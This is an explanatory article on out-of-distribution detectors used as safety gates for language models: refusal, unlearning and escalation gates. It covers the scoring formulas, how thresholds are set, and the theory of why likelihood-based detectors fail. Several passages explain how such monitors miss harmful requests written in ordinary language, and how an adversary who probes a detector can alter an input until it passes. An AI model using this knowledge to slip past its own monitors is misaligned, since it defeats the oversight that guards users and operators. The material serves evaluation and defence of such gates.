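# Energy and likelihood based out-of-distribution detectors as safety gates: how they fail

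## What the scores measure and how a threshold makes a gate

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning system's training data. Inputs from the same source are called in-distribution. Most classifiers rely on a closed-world assumption that every input they receive in use will be in-distribution, but in practice some are not. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. The classifier has labels only for dishes, so without a further check it labels the face as a dish. The paper's other example is a self-driving car, which should warn the driver and hand over control when a scene is unlike anything in its training data.

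Developers of language models have since adopted the idea as a safety measure. A detector scores each request or conversation for unfamiliarity, and a rule called a gate compares the score with a threshold. Depending on the result, the system refuses the request, switches on a modification that suppresses unwanted knowledge, or passes the conversation to a reviewer.

Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the ideas behind the score and the threshold to a 1969 definition of outliers as samples that "deviate markedly from other members of the sample". They point out that the definition doesn't specify how to measure deviation or how much of it counts as "markedly". In a modern detector, the score measures the deviation and the threshold sets how much is enough to count.

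An input can deviate through semantic shift, where the content is new, or covariate shift, where only the appearance is new. A photograph of an animal that belongs to none of the known classes is a semantic shift, while a pencil sketch of a familiar animal is a covariate shift. Most OOD detectors aim to detect semantic shift, but their scores can also respond to covariate shift.

### Four scores

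Every score compares an input with reference data, either directly or through a trained model. The reference data are the examples from which the detector learns which inputs are familiar. Log-likelihood is high for familiar inputs, and the other three common scores are high for unfamiliar ones.

**Log-likelihood** needs a generative model, that is, a model that assigns a probability (or a probability density) to a whole input. A language model does this token by token, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives each token a probability in light of the tokens before it, and the product of these is the likelihood of the text. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

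$$\log p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Some image models process pixels in the same way. Each additional token can only lower the sum, so a long text scores below a short one even when both are ordinary.

**Perplexity** removes that effect by averaging over the *n* tokens before taking the exponential:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

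Perplexity needs the same generative model. If the model gives every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. Because perplexity averages over tokens, a short burst of nonsense in a long, fluent text raises the score only a little. For example, if a message has 95 tokens with probability one half and five with probability one in ten thousand, its perplexity is about 3.1. Without those five tokens, it would be 2.

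The **energy score** needs only a classifier's logits, the raw numbers that the network produces for each label before it converts them to probabilities. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it for a classifier with *K* labels as

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

where *f<sub>i</sub>(x)* is the logit for label *i* and *T* is a temperature, usually 1. Large logits give a low energy, which Liu and colleagues read as familiar, on the argument that energy tracks the density of the inputs. The score retains something that class probabilities discard. Logits of (9, 1, 0) and (3, −5, −6) produce identical probabilities, about 99.95 per cent for the first label, yet their energies are −9.0 and −3.0. A language model has one logit for every token in its vocabulary, so the same formula yields an energy at each position in a text.

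**Mahalanobis distance** needs stored features: the internal activations that a network produces for the reference data, boiled down to a mean *μ* and a covariance matrix *Σ*. Detectors commonly use the squared form,

$$D^2(x) = (f(x)-\mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f(x)-\mu)$$

where *f(x)* is now the feature vector of the new input. The covariance rescales each direction by how much the reference data vary along it. Suppose the reference features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, with no correlation between the two. A point five units from the mean along the first direction has a squared distance of 0.25, and a point five units away along the second has 25. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the score for image classifiers with one mean per class and a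 covariance that all classes share, and they measured the distance to the nearest class. They note that the distance corresponds to the log-density of a Gaussian distribution. So although this detector requires no generative model of the input, it does assume a rather simple one for the features.

### From a score to a gate

A score alone refuses nothing. To set a threshold, a developer usually collects a calibration set of harmless examples, scores them all, and picks the value that only a small share of them exceed. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the rule as

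$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big)$$

where *C* is the calibration set, *α* is the share of false alarms the developer will tolerate, and *Q* is the empirical quantile. The gate fires when *s(x)* exceeds *τ<sub>α</sub>*. With 200 calibration prompts, one of the settings in their experiments, a 5 per cent budget places the threshold so that about ten prompts lie above it. A 1 per cent budget leaves about two, and a couple of odd prompts more or less in the sample can then move the threshold a good deal.

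Reference data and calibration data have different roles, even when a developer takes both from one pool. Changing the reference data changes the scores and therefore the threshold, while changing the calibration set changes only the threshold.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a gate flags. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful inputs that it flags. The quantile rule controls only the false-positive rate, and only for traffic that resembles the calibration set. Recall at that threshold depends on the detector, and a developer can estimate it only from harmful examples they already have.

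The effect of both rates also depends on how many harmful and harmless requests the service receives. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its gate has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and a recall of 90 per cent. The gate catches 90 harmful requests and flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

Papers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots recall against the false-positive rate over all thresholds. The area equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one (Hendrycks and Gimpel, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, 2016), with ties counted as one half (*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2026). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect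 ranking gives 1.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless as a gate. For example, it might rank every harmful request above 90 per cent of harmless ones and below the remaining 10 per cent, which might be harmless requests in rare languages or odd formats. Its AUROC would be 0.90, the bottom of the band that Hendrycks and Gimpel label "excellent" on a scale they call debatable. But if the threshold is set for a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, or even 5, it falls among those odd but harmless requests, above every harmful one, and recall is zero. Tehabsim and colleagues object to AUROC as a primary security measure because it averages over false-positive rates that no operator would accept. They recommend reporting recall at a stated low false-positive rate, separately for each family of attack.

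### Two meanings of "FPR at 95%"

One common summary fixes a threshold, but authors disagree about which class should set it. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) treat familiar images as the positive class. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 per cent of familiar images, then report the share of foreign images it also accepts. Liu and colleagues do the same, as image papers usually do.

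Some papers on language models reverse this. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) set the threshold so that the detector catches 95 per cent of harmful prompts, and report the share of safe prompts it flags by mistake. Outside language-model safety, *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) also counts out-of-distribution inputs as the positives, for both images and text.

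The image convention fixes the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent and reports the rate of misses, while the other convention fixes the miss rate at 5 per cent and reports the rate of false alarms. The imaginary detector above scores 100 per cent under the image convention, because every harmful request gets through, and 10 per cent under the other. AUROC does not show this difference, because it stays the same when the positive class and the sign of the score are both swapped. An operator who calibrates only on harmless examples cannot set the second convention's threshold, because it depends on a sample of harmful prompts.

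### Three gates and what their errors cost

A **refusal gate** blocks a request before the model answers it, or cuts an answer short. Its reference data are usually safe prompts. Ganguly and colleagues use about 40,000 from three public collections of instructions and conversations, and include no harmful examples. A false alarm denies a legitimate user an answer, which happens most often to people whose requests look least like the reference data. A miss lets a harmful request reach the model, and then only the model's training to decline such requests and any later filter can prevent a harmful answer.

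**Machine unlearning** is meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as private data or hazardous technical detail. Examples of that knowledge make up the forget set. O3, a system described in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), uses the forget set as its reference data, so familiar inputs trigger the gate instead of unfamiliar ones. The detector measures how close a question is to the forget set, partly by Mahalanobis distance. The result determines how strongly the system loads an adapter, a small set of extra weights that suppresses the unwanted answers. The loading strength ranges from 0 to 1, with no single cut-off. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a related design, in which questions that match part of the forget set trigger a change to the model's activations and all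 others run unmodified.

In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) train the model until forget-set content has high energy and retained content has low energy. Their method, EUA, sets the threshold midway between the two target levels and replaces any answer above it with a refusal. Training therefore creates the gap that the gate relies on, whereas other detectors use whatever gap already exists.

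A false alarm from an unlearning gate withholds or spoils an answer the model should have kept. Under O3, this can be hard to notice because the adapter learns from random labels or from replies such as "I don't know", so the user may see only a wrong answer or a claim of ignorance. The harm from a miss depends on the design. O3 leaves the original model's weights unchanged, so a question the detector misses reaches a model that still has all its original knowledge. EUA also changes the model, so a miss exposes only what the training failed to remove.

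An escalation gate sends a conversation to a human or to a stronger reviewing system. Its reference data are ordinary conversations. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) pairs an out-of-distribution detector with a guard model, a classifier trained on examples of safe and unsafe conversations. The guard model checks whether a conversation is safe, and the detector checks whether it is familiar. A conversation that fails either check should be flagged. The paper's threshold lets through 99 per cent of safe, familiar conversations.

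If the system only queues the conversation for review, a false alarm barely affects the user and takes up some of the reviewer's time. A single error therefore does less harm with escalation than with the other two gates, but reviewers have limited time, and a queue full of unusual but harmless conversations can keep them from reaching the cases that matter. If the detector misses a failure nobody foresaw, the failure goes unexamined and may recur.

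### Unfamiliar and harmful are different properties

None of the four scores measures harm, so they can't separate a harmless but unusual request from a harmful one, or catch a request that is ordinary apart from what it asks for. Feng and colleagues state that not all anomalous situations are unsafe, and they tested this by machine-translating safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of the translations, but adding the Mahalanobis detector made the monitor flag 98.4 per cent of them. Translation is a covariate shift because it changes the surface of the text but keeps the meaning, and the detector treated the translations as though their content were new.

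The opposite case is a harmful request in everyday words, such as a polite, well-spelled question about making a poison. Ganguly and colleagues hold that adversarial prompts are out-of-distribution by definition, because they must depart from natural language to work. That is plausible for an attack that appends a string of gibberish, but much less plausible for the poison question, which is written in ordinary language. Tehabsim and colleagues observe that many jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) keep the harmful intent while changing its wording and structure. The formal set-up of *Trust The Typical* also merges the two properties by putting off-topic queries in the same category as toxic and adversarial ones.

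Some theory explains why the gap is hard to close. The likelihood ratio is the density of an input among foreign inputs divided by its density among familiar ones. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* notes that this ratio achieves the highest possible recall at every false-positive rate. A detector that learns only from safe prompts can estimate only the denominator. Ranking inputs by the denominator is optimal if foreign inputs are spread evenly over everything a user could type, but harmful requests are not, because they are mostly sentences about recognisable subjects in languages that people speak.

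Each gate therefore depends on a different assumption linking its score to its purpose. A refusal gate works only if harmful prompts look unlike safe ones. O3 works only if questions about forgotten material resemble the forget set and other questions do not, while EUA works only if high energy means "forgotten" and not merely "difficult" or "unknown". Escalation depends on the weakest assumption, that unfamiliar conversations contain unforeseen failures often enough to justify the reviewers' time.

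Four failures can break these links. A generative model may assign foreign inputs a higher likelihood than its own training data. This is possible because a distribution's typical set, the region where almost all its samples fall, need not contain its points of highest density. An adversary who can probe the detector may alter an input until its score crosses the threshold but keep its harmful content. Near-distribution inputs, which resemble the reference data in most respects but differ in the one that matters, may receive ordinary scores without any tampering. Finally, a threshold that gave the intended false-positive rate on the calibration set may give a different rate when the traffic changes or the developer updates the model.

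## Image models that rate foreign images above their training data

A model that has learned the density of its training data ought to give a low density to anything else. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed using this to detect novel inputs, and by the late 2010s generative image models seemed good enough to make it work. In 2018 two groups independently found that it could fail badly. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, and Choi, Jang and Alemi, in *WAIC, but Why?*, trained models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN, than to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

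Both groups worked mainly with Glow, which is a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible network *f* that turns an image *x* into a vector of the same size, and training pushes these vectors towards a simple distribution, usually a standard normal. The log-likelihood of an image is then

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

where *p<sub>Z</sub>* is the simple distribution. The last term, the volume term, measures how much the network stretches the space around the image.

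Nalisnick and colleagues report bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so lower means more likely. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 on unseen CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.389 on house numbers from SVHN. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so this gap of about one bit per value means the average log-likelihoods differ by some 3,300 bits. Glow trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, averaged 2.958 on unseen clothing and 1.833 on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The histograms showed the whole foreign set shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few odd images could not account for the averages. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, likelihood separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.075, where guessing would give 0.5. This means a random house number received a higher likelihood than a random photograph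 more than nine times in ten.

The inversion also appeared when Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CelebA (celebrity faces) and tested it on SVHN, and when they trained it on ImageNet (a large, varied photo collection) and tested it on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also found it in PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and in a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, came later and have the same problem. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, measured an AUROC of 0.064 for a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

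The effect occurs in only one direction. A Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood, as expected, so flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would miss them. It would also miss random noise, which Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), could separate perfectly from CIFAR-10 by its low likelihood. Averaging five independently trained Glows left the gap almost unchanged. Stopping the training early would not have helped either, because the SVHN and CIFAR-10 likelihood curves never crossed during training.

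The result is strange because images sampled from these models look like the training data. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers, even though it assigns them higher likelihoods than the images it does generate.

### Why less varied images can score higher

Nalisnick and colleagues offer an explanation based on variance. They approximate the model's log-density by a second-order expansion around a point *x*<sub>0</sub>. If the training data and the foreign data both have their mean at that point, the lower-order terms cancel and the difference in average log-likelihood is

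$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big\}$$

Here *q* is the foreign distribution, *p*\* is the training distribution and the two *Σ*s are their covariance matrices. The second derivative is the curvature of the log-density, which is negative at a peak. If the foreign data vary less than the training data, the difference in covariance is also negative. The product is then positive, and the foreign data score higher.

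SVHN and CIFAR-10 fit this description. Their average pixel values are close, and SVHN has less variance in each of the three colour channels: 49.6 against 61.9, 52.7 against 59.2, and 53.6 against 68.1, summed over pixel positions. The formula predicts that a restricted Glow whose volume term is the same for every image will give SVHN a higher likelihood whatever the network's weights, and the trained model did so. In the paper's words, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. In a further test, pulling pixel values towards mid-grey, which shrinks the variance, raised the likelihood of both data sets.

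The approximation is crude, as they acknowledge. It holds only near the expansion point and assumes equal means, and its sign is guaranteed only for the restricted Glow. In the ordinary Glow, the volume term caused SVHN to score higher than CIFAR-10.

The argument is exact for a normal distribution. Under a perfect model of a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions, the log-density of a point is a constant minus half its squared distance from the origin. True samples have a squared distance of about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. If foreign inputs come from a normal distribution with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5, their squared distance is about 250. They therefore score on average (1,000 − 250)/2 = 375 nats (the natural-log counterpart of bits) higher than true samples. The formula gives the same result, since the curvature is −1 and the variance difference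 is −0.75 in each of the 1,000 dimensions. The origin scores highest, about 500 nats above a true sample, although in practice the distribution never produces it.

A gate that rejects low likelihoods would accept all of these foreign inputs, even though no true sample has a squared distance near 250, which is almost 17 standard deviations below the average.

### Typical sets

The example works because density is not probability. The probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume, and in 1,000 dimensions the region near the origin has next to no volume. Nearly all the samples fall in a thin shell at a distance of about √1,000 ≈ 31.6. That shell is the distribution's typical set. Formally, the set contains the points (or sequences of points) whose average negative log-density lies within a small margin *ε* of the entropy, which is the average over the whole distribution. For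 a standard normal in *d* dimensions and a single point, the condition comes to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\,d - \lVert x\rVert^2\,\big| \le \varepsilon$$

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), from the same group, proposes that images of house numbers, like points near the origin, lie where the density is high but outside the typical set. This would explain why the model never generates them.

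Choi and colleagues considered the same explanation and found it incomplete. If Glow worked as designed, it would map CIFAR-10 photographs to a shell of radius √3,072 ≈ 55.4. Instead, it mapped CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA to shells with mean radii between 42 and 54. Scoring images by their distance from the theoretical shell, rather than by plain likelihood, raised the AUROC for SVHN from 0.075 to 0.744, but lowered it from 0.756 to 0.229 for CelebA and from 0.938 to 0.123 for a shrunken ImageNet.

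A poor match between the training data and a model's latent prior can't be the general explanation for the inversion. PixelCNN has no latent prior and shows the inversion anyway. In the ordinary Glow, the prior term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as it should be when CIFAR-10 is the training data. The variance argument for the restricted Glow holds for any log-concave prior, including the Laplace and logistic distributions. A poor match can still make a detector unreliable. When the training data miss the region where the prior has its mass, neither the density nor the distance from the shell shows how typical an image is. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which the best-fitting normal curve peaks at zero, a value highly atypical of the data.

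Kamkari and colleagues offer more direct evidence. Their flow trained on FashionMNIST assigned notably lower likelihoods to its own generated images than to MNIST digits. Generated images follow the model's distribution even when the model fits its training data badly, so bad fit alone does not explain their lower likelihoods. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) found that a generalised typicality test worked well on the earlier benchmarks, and therefore concluded that the failures of plain likelihood are not clear proof of miscalibrated models.

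### Simple images, local patterns and low dimension

Serrà and colleagues tested a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 on many data sets. Images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihoods, followed by written characters on empty backgrounds and then clothing. Colourful photographs with busy backgrounds scored low, and random noise scored lowest. To isolate the effect of complexity, they averaged noise images over larger and larger blocks, from single pixels up to the full 32-pixel width, and the likelihood rose at each step. They then used the size of the losslessly compressed image file as a measure of complexity. Its correlation with log-likelihood was stronger than −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and stronger than −0.75 for models trained on FashionMNIST. A file compressor not fitted to the training data would therefore detect foreign images about as well as the trained model's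 likelihood does.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give the theoretical counterpart. The average log-likelihood of foreign data splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x)] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\Vert\,p) - \mathbb{H}[q]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the foreign distribution is from the model, which is what a detector needs. The entropy H measures how varied the foreign data are, regardless of the model. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the foreign inputs lose 318 nats from their divergence but gain 693 from their lower entropy, which leaves the net gain of 375 nats given earlier. The decomposition applies to averages, but the paper shows that a large enough average gap makes the inversion likely for individual inputs too. The paper does not measure how much each term contributes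 for real images, because entropy is very hard to estimate in high dimensions.

They also concede that if no image could belong to both data sets, a perfect model would give foreign images zero density and the divergence would be infinite. Real models give house numbers a high density, so on that assumption model misfit must be part of the cause. Kamkari and colleagues find it extremely plausible that CIFAR-10 and SVHN share no images. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, reply in effect that even the slightest Gaussian noise on either data set makes the two overlap.

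The best evidence suggests that a model trained on dogs and trucks assigns high density to house numbers because of local patterns, such as smooth patches and edges, that all natural images share. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, tested this with a model that predicts each pixel only from earlier pixels at most three rows or columns away. Its samples have no recognisable content, yet it scored 3.25 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, against 3.12 for a full PixelCNN, and both models scored 2.13 on SVHN. What the full model had learned about the larger structure of photographs therefore reduced the score by 0.13 bits on photographs and did not change it on house numbers. That 0.13 bits, the part of the score that could distinguish a dog from a house number, is about an eighth of the 0.99-bit gap between the two data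 sets, which depends on smoothness. In *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022), a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 similarly reconstructed the individual pixels of SVHN images with lower error than those of CIFAR-10 images.

Kamkari and colleagues explain how such a region can have high density and still almost never produce a sample. They propose that simple images vary in fewer independent ways and therefore lie near a surface of lower dimension. They illustrate this with a mixture of two normal distributions in three dimensions, where the main component is shaped like a flat disc and the stray component like a needle. Suppose both are 1 unit wide in their long directions and 0.0001 in their short ones, and the needle has a weight of one in a thousand. The density at the centre of the needle is then ten times that at the centre of the disc, yet 999 samples out of 1,000 come from the disc. This also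 explains the one-way effect. If the foreign data were more complex than the training data, a high density over them would add up to a large probability, and the model would generate them.

These explanations are more compatible than the papers sometimes suggest. Low dimension, low entropy and low variance all mean that the foreign images occupy little volume, so they can have high density but negligible probability. The local-pattern account explains why the density is high there, and Kamkari and colleagues treat it as complementary to their own. It may also explain why the effect is less of a problem for other kinds of data. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the premise that the effect is rare in tabular data, and Choi and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.946 on credit-card fraud using an approximation to plain likelihood.

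### Remedies and where they stop working

The typicality test flags inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as too low. It takes a batch of *M* inputs, averages their negative log-likelihoods, and measures how far this average is from that of the training data. Held-out training examples set the threshold. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent, the test flagged 42 per cent of SVHN batches of two and all batches of ten.

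The need for batches seriously limits the test's use as a gate, because a gate usually has to decide on one request at a time and can't assume that the next nine come from the same source. Other pairs of data sets were harder to separate. The test flagged only about 20 per cent of batches from CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10, even with 150 images per batch. When Glow was trained on CelebA, the likelihoods of the CIFAR photographs overlapped those of the faces so closely that the CIFAR photographs looked slightly more typical than unseen faces did. No threshold on likelihood, one-sided or two-sided, can separate data sets whose likelihoods overlap this closely.

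Choi and colleagues proposed a different score, the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC). It is the average log-likelihood over several independently trained models minus the variance between them, so it penalises inputs on which the models disagree. With five Glow models, WAIC reached an AUROC of 1.00 on SVHN. Choi and colleagues said they could not explain this result, because in a simple Gaussian case WAIC, like likelihood, is highest at the origin. The 2019 typicality paper reports a failed attempt to replicate it.

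A likelihood ratio compares the model with a second one that captures only what is common to all inputs of that kind. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat an input as a mixture of background and meaningful content. They train the second model on corrupted copies of the training data, in which they replace a random share of the pixels or symbols, typically 10 to 20 per cent. The score is

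$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p_{\theta}(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

where *p*<sub>θ₀</sub> is the background model. If both models capture the background equally well, its contribution cancels. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the entropy of the incoming data cancels as well, on average. The method depends on the amount of corruption, which the authors tuned on a separate set of foreign examples or on simulated ones. Zhang and colleagues use their local model as the denominator instead, which needs no corrupted data but does need a sensible idea of what "local" means.

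Serrà and colleagues' complexity correction is also a likelihood ratio, with a file compressor as the second model. It subtracts an image's compressed size *L*(*x*), in bits per dimension, from its negative log-likelihood in the same units. On Glow, this raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 for SVHN and from 0.024 to 1.000 for constant-colour images. The gain for CIFAR-100 was much smaller, from 0.582 to 0.736, and with PixelCNN++ the result was 0.535, barely better than guessing. Even the 0.736 overstates how well the method detects foreign images, because they were compared with CIFAR-10's training images, and unseen CIFAR-10 images scored 0.618 on the same test.

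Kamkari and colleagues' remedy adds a second threshold. Their detector accepts an image only if its likelihood is high and the model's density also extends in many directions around it. For a flow, they estimate the number of directions by counting how many singular values of the network's Jacobian exceed a cut-off. They compared this with the two ratio methods on the same trained flows, including pairs on which plain likelihood already works:

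| Trained on → foreign images | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Likelihood ratio | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.073 | 0.939 | 0.666 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.299 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.391 | 0.479 | 0.396 | 0.655 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.302 | 0.987 |
| SVHN → CelebA | 0.996 | 0.639 | 0.099 | 0.996 |

The last two rows are the most informative because both ratio methods did worse there than the score they were meant to repair. Earlier papers tended to leave such pairs out because they were easy. An operator who doesn't know what kind of foreign input to expect cannot tell whether a correction will help or hurt. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Ren and colleagues, who developed their method on PixelCNN++ rather than on flows. It also favors the two-threshold method, whose AUROC assumes the best pair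 of thresholds at every false-positive rate, which no one could pick from familiar examples alone. Even with that advantage, the method reached only 0.655 on faces.

*OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) found that partly trained flows often detect foreign images better than fully trained ones when the score draws on individual layers. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues that nearly all the proposed remedies reduce a model to one or a few numbers derived from its overall likelihood. Its own method, like the typicality test, works on batches.

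### What a perfect density model would not guarantee

Better models might seem the obvious way out. Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a perfect one would guarantee nothing, because density depends on how one chooses to describe the data. If an invertible function *f* converts one description into another, the density changes according to

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}$$

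Density falls where *f* spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together. The volume term in a flow's likelihood accounts for this change.

How a detector ranks points by density depends on how the data are recorded. If a quantity *x* between 0 and 1 has density 2*x*, the density is 1.8 at *x* = 0.9 and 0.6 at *x* = 0.3, so a detector that rejects low densities would reject 0.3 first. Recording *x*<sup>4</sup> instead loses no information, since taking the fourth root recovers *x*. But the density is now about 0.62 at the first point and 5.6 at the second, so the order is reversed. If *x*<sup>2</sup> were recorded, every point would have a density of 1 and the detector could not rank them.

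Le Lan and Dinh prove that for any strictly positive density on a convex space, and any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible change of description under which the density of each point equals its score. Typicality tests also depend on density, so they fail too. A second result shows that the problem remains even if the description must make the data follow a known distribution, such as a standard normal. In two or more dimensions, an invertible map can swap the densities of any two points and leave the overall distribution unchanged. An outlier can therefore exchange densities with an ordinary point even when the distribution is known and modelled perfectly.

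Another constructed example is an image of almost entirely near-black pixels with a few white ones. A detector with the true density flags one particular shade of dark grey, whereas a viewer would pick out the white pixels as the anomaly. The white pixels' values fall in such a narrow range that their density equals that of the black ones.

The theorems show that bad descriptions of the input exist, but not that the usual ones are bad. The paper notes that, to its authors' knowledge, people rarely choose input features to confuse a detector. It argues that anyone who relies on density assumes, usually without saying so, that the chosen description suits the task. A likelihood ratio avoids part of this problem because the same volume factor appears in the numerator and denominator and cancels. However, it requires an explicit guess about how the foreign inputs are distributed, and the results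 on SVHN-trained flows show how a poor guess can hurt detection.

### Embeddings and tokens

The argument also applies to detectors that estimate a density over embeddings, the vectors of real numbers in which a network encodes a text or an image. These include Mahalanobis distance, which assumes that the features are normally distributed. Rotating or rescaling the embeddings does not change how the scores rank inputs, because an invertible linear map shifts every log-density by the same amount and leaves the refitted Mahalanobis distance unchanged. Nonlinear changes can reorder the scores, however, and switching to a different encoder or layer is generally a nonlinear change. A detector that works well on one encoder's embeddings therefore has to be tested again on another's. Ganguly and colleagues found the inversion in text embeddings too.

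A language model's likelihood is built from the probabilities of discrete tokens. Unlike densities, these probabilities have no volume factor, so renumbering the tokens does not change them. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction does not apply directly to discrete inputs, but they see a looser parallel in the choice of tokenizer, since splitting the same text differently can change its probability.

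The theorem therefore doesn't apply to token probabilities, but they can still be higher for foreign data than for training data. The PixelCNN that Nalisnick and colleagues trained also assigns probabilities to discrete values, the 256 levels of each pixel, and it assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to its training data. The entropy decomposition also holds for discrete data, so repetitive or formulaic text could be expected to score as familiar even when the training data contained nothing like it.

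The closest case to text in this literature is Ren and colleagues' work on bacterial DNA. They trained a recurrent network, a type once standard for language, on sequences of the letters A, C, G and T, and tested whether its likelihood could detect bacteria from classes missing from the training data. The AUROC was 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of G and C in a sequence, a background statistic only weakly related to which bacterium the sequence came from. Ren and colleagues suggest that common function words may have the same effect in text, but their experiments covered only DNA and images.

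## The energy score of image classifiers

These failures were one reason Liu and colleagues looked for a familiarity score outside generative modelling. They took it from an ordinary image classifier, which learns only to distinguish a fixed set of labels and is much easier to train than a generative model.

### From logits to an energy

An energy-based model gives each pairing of an input *x* and a label *y* a number, the energy *E*(*x*, *y*), which is low when the two belong together. The Gibbs distribution, which comes from statistical physics, turns these energies into label probabilities:

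$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{-E(x,y)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{-E(x,j)/T}}$$

A classifier computes its label probabilities with the softmax function, which has the same form, with the logit *f<sub>y</sub>*(*x*) in place of −*E*(*x*, *y*). Setting *E*(*x*, *y*) = −*f<sub>y</sub>*(*x*) therefore makes any classifier an energy-based model. In physics, the free energy of such a system is −*T* times the logarithm of the denominator. Substituting the logits gives the energy score defined earlier. Liu and colleagues recommend a temperature of 1, because higher values made familiar and foreign images harder to separate.

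They wanted to replace softmax confidence, the probability of the top label. With *T* = 1, the two scores are related by

$$\log p_{\max}(x)=f_{\max}(x)+E(x)$$

where *f*<sub>max</sub> is the largest logit. Familiar images tend to have a higher top logit and a lower energy, so the sum cancels part of the difference between familiar and foreign images. In the paper's illustration, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

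### Results on CIFAR-10

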